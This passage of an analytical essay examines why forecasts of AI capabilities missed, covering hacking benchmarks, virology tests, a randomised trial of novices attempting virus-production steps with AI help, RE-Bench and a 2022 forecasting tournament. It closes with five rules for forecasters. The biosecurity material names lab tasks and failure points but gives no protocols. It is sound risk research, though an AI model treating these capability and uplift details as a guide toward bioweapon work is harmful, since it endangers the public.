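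The choice of questions also matters, because organisers prefer benchmarks with low scores to tests that AI has already mastered. A low score can result from poor testing as well as from a weak model, so this preference tends to select benchmarks whose scores understate AI's ability. On *Cybench*, for example, o1 had already beaten the best score that the organisers gave respondents.

Hindsight makes all six explanations sound more convincing than they should. If AI had stalled in 2025, we could have explained that just as easily by saying that contest puzzles are unlike real attacks, errors accumulate and exploit data is scarce. Explanations published before the outcome deserve more trust. Turtayev and colleagues argued in December 2024 that testers were missing much of what models could do, and Pimpale and colleagues warned two months later that their forecasts might be too conservative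 because of reasoning models.

Weak elicitation and the change of pace in late 2024 are therefore the best-supported explanations, and together they can produce a large error. If the October 2024 forecaster had used the slower doubling time and started from a horizon seven times too short, they would have predicted August 2029 for the ability that arrived in April 2026, more than three years late. This overstates the error, because the sevenfold gap comes from 2026 models, which benefit more from a large budget than 2024 models did.

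Three years is still less than half the error in the 2023 survey. The question's format explains some of the rest, and many respondents probably knew little about computer security.

The other explanations have narrower support. The belief that AI would need special training data to hack well clearly affected the NCSC's 2024 assessment, but there is little sign of it in other forecasts. The habit of judging future AI by current models could explain several official statements, but none of the forecasts based on trend lines. Considering each obstacle to an attack separately may be why completed attacks surprised so many people, but few forecasters published their reasoning about whole attacks, so we can't tell how many made that mistake.

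## What do the misses imply for forecasting other dangerous capabilities?

Forecasters have underestimated AI at hacking, mathematics and written virology tests. But they greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a real laboratory, and they were almost exactly right about one test of AI research. Forecasters should therefore ask which kinds of task produced the errors, rather than move every forecast about AI a few years earlier because of the hacking record.

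### Biology: too slow on paper, too fast in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median respondent thought this would happen after 2030, according to the study's abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then compared OpenAI's o3 model with teams of virologists and found that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

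That error affected the experts' estimates of danger. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By their own reasoning, the higher figure applied within months. They also thought precautions could reverse most of such an increase. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, they estimated that better safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

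A virology test measures what a model knows, but a novice still has to do the experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, that directly tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models without their safety filters. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no protocols to follow.

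Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had collected forecasts from 77 people:

| Source | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts, median | 30% | 40% |
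| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| The trial team's planning assumption | 19% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the small sample doesn't explain why the forecasts were wrong. If 27% of the AI group had been able to finish, about 21 people should have done so.

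AI did help people get further. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. In that group, 69% kept their cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.6.

In the same summer, OpenAI first rated a model High for biological risk, which the AI Digest respondents had thought unlikely. So forecasts about AI helping novices with biology were too low for a company's risk rating but too high for laboratory work.

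Results from biology tests done on a computer look much more like the hacking record. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of tasks as novices with only the internet. AISI reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols.

Some people took the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the barrier, while others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives evidence for the second view from participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 of them used a workable plan in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Choosing the right plan was purely computational,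 and the models often gave bad advice about it. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can already help with laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that novices in AISI's internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. Automation could weaken the physical barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells.

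### AI research: a good forecast of a narrow test

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching a solution by human experts. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13.

The match is a little less impressive than it looks. The result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models released around that time might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast scores above about 1.8, the maximum possible according to information in the survey. The time allowed also matters. Binksmith and colleagues note that OpenAI's o4-mini beat the median human expert in spring 2025 when it had 32 hours in total.

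Even a perfect forecast of RE-Bench scores would be weak evidence of whether AI will speed up AI research, because the benchmark's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves huge bodies of code and several projects at once. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about the speed-up itself, specifically whether AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

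The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Assuming AI had first beaten human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, their estimates were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would get that far. A superhuman score on RE-Bench would barely have changed their estimates, because many already expected models to master it by 2027. The two groups still disagreed strongly about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median superforecaster gave a probability below 0.5% and the median expert gave one above 18%.

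How much AI has sped up research remains an open question. The best published RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was still below 1.4, a level one participant described as roughly the average of the best human scores. AI is also completing ever longer software tasks, a skill researchers need, but the length of those tasks doesn't measure how much faster research as a whole is going.

### The 2022 tournament

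The broadest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what actually happened, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports:

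| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

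Forecasters had made similar misses before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, organised by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Forecasts in a follow-up contest for 2023 were also too low.

The tournament's participants expected far too much of green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high, and the experts' was 60 times as high. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

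Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On the climate questions above and in the laboratory trial, superforecasters expected less change than experts and were more accurate. They also expected less change on the AI questions, but there it made them less accurate than experts. Their advantage in the laboratory trial may therefore come from a general habit of expecting little change, and if so, we can't infer from it whether they understood the biology.

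Individual participants also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. Accuracy on the 38 questions was also unrelated to participants' views about long-term catastrophe, so we can't use it to decide whose warnings about 2100 to believe.

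### When to expect an underestimate

Forecasters have been most likely to underestimate AI on tasks done entirely on a computer, especially when a program can check the answer and the model gets rapid feedback. Hacking contests and mathematics problems with definite answers both fit this description well.

These conditions make a surprise more likely but don't guarantee one, as the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath showed. The virology test only partly meets these conditions, because it has fixed answers but the experiments it covers give slow feedback.

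Physical work differs from hacking because cells take days to grow and a mistake can waste a week. A model can't make up for these delays by trying a thousand times overnight. It can't do that when building carbon-capture plants either.

Dependence on people is a less reliable reason to expect slow progress. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. But they expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to be $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion, which Epoch AI considered the survey's most striking result. People can adopt a useful product quickly even if their opinions change slowly.

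Many dangerous capabilities combine both kinds of task. Making a biological weapon, for example, requires planning the work and then carrying it out. A forecaster should estimate the two parts separately, expect surprises mainly in the planning, and treat the slower part as the limit on the overall capability.

### Five rules for a forecaster

The hacking misses suggest five working rules. To see how they apply elsewhere, suppose Active Site repeats its trial in 2027 with that year's models, and we want to forecast what share of the AI group will complete all three core tasks. After learning the 2025 result, the people Parry and colleagues surveyed gave median forecasts of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

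A forecasting question should first name the test and the token budget, because a larger budget more than tripled GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks. In the laboratory trial, how participants used the models limited results more than the budget did. Some used almost no tokens in eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. A question about such a trial should therefore specify the participants' training, as well as the tasks, the time allowed, the models, whether safety filters are on, and whether participants use chatbots or agents.

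Second, forecasters should predict capability and harm separately. In hacking, they underestimated AI's performance on *Cybench* but expected a major AI-assisted attack too soon. In biology, Parry and colleagues asked for forecasts of both the trial's success rate and the risk of an outbreak. Respondents' median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, when they assumed that the AI group's success rate was five times the internet group's (25% versus 5%).

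Third, forecasters should note the date of their evidence, since the AI Digest respondents based their *Cybench* forecasts on an outdated score. The laboratory result is also old. METR (2026) notes that developers launched four new leading models while the trial was running, and a 2027 trial would use models about two years newer than the 2025 ones.

The notebook data allow a rough update. Suppose the new models gave a workable DNA plan to 54 of the 60 people who requested materials, instead of 29, and 41% of those with a workable plan still succeeded. About 22 people would then complete that task instead of 12. If the other two tasks stayed as hard as before, the share completing all three might nearly double, from 5% to about 10%. The 10% estimate could be too high, because people who followed bad advice may have been less skilled at lab work, or too low if newer models help with the other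 tasks as well.

Fourth, forecasters should give more probability to the event happening much sooner than expected. AI reached 90% on *Cybench* at or near the early end of Pimpale and colleagues' three-year range. When the question asks for a score, as it does here, they should give more probability to scores much higher than expected. Even if the true success rate were exactly 10%, the result in a group of 77 would usually fall anywhere from about 5% to 15% by chance. Uncertainty about the models widens this further, so a sensible 80% range might be 3% to 25%. Half of the respondents' forecasts for the 2026 repeat lay between 6% and 7.5%, a gap of about one participant. Their close agreement doesn't mean anyone could predict the result so precisely.

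Forecasters can give more probability to early breakthroughs with little harm to their Brier scores, where lower is better. Raising the probability of a breakthrough from 5% to 15% adds 0.02 to the score if it doesn't happen and subtracts 0.18 if it does. The change improves the average score if such breakthroughs happen more than one time in ten. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes in the table an average probability of about 10%, and all four happened.

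Fifth, forecasters should decide in advance which test will replace one that stops being useful. Some tests saturate, which means they become too easy to separate the best models, as *Cybench* did. A trial in which 5% of people succeed is far from saturated, but it could still become irrelevant, as RAND's trial of novice hackers did once agents could solve its challenges almost alone. If AI agents can run laboratory equipment by 2027, a trial of novices with chatbots may not measure the main danger.

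METR argues for running such trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Leading biology benchmarks can cost about as much to build, and models often beat them within months.

### Can one field support general rules?

A sceptic could reasonably object that hacking is a single field with about ten gradable forecasts, most of which missed the same few advances. The hacking record clearly does not provide a fixed correction for other forecasts. Multiplying the expected gain by 1.7 would have corrected the *Cybench* forecast, but it would have produced an impossible forecast of 111% on SWE-bench Verified. Applying the same factor to the benefit that forecasters expected from AI in the laboratory would have raised their forecast from 27% to about 38%, but the actual result was 5%.

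The objection is weaker against rules that don't depend on errors running in one direction. Naming the test, dating the evidence and separating capability from harm would make sense even if forecasters had overestimated AI's hacking ability. Planning for saturation makes sense as long as tests sometimes become too easy, as the virology test did. Of the five rules, widening the early tail is the most vulnerable to the objection. The mathematics misses support it, but they may not be independent evidence, since the same general advances in AI probably helped with both mathematics and hacking.

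Biology forecasters also needed to find out what people can do without AI, a rule missing from the hacking record. Virologists expected 30% of novices to finish the three tasks using only the internet, but 6.6% did. Knowing more about AI models would not have corrected that mistake. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies to estimate how often people succeed without AI, because their own expert consultations and small tests had also made the tasks look easier than they were.
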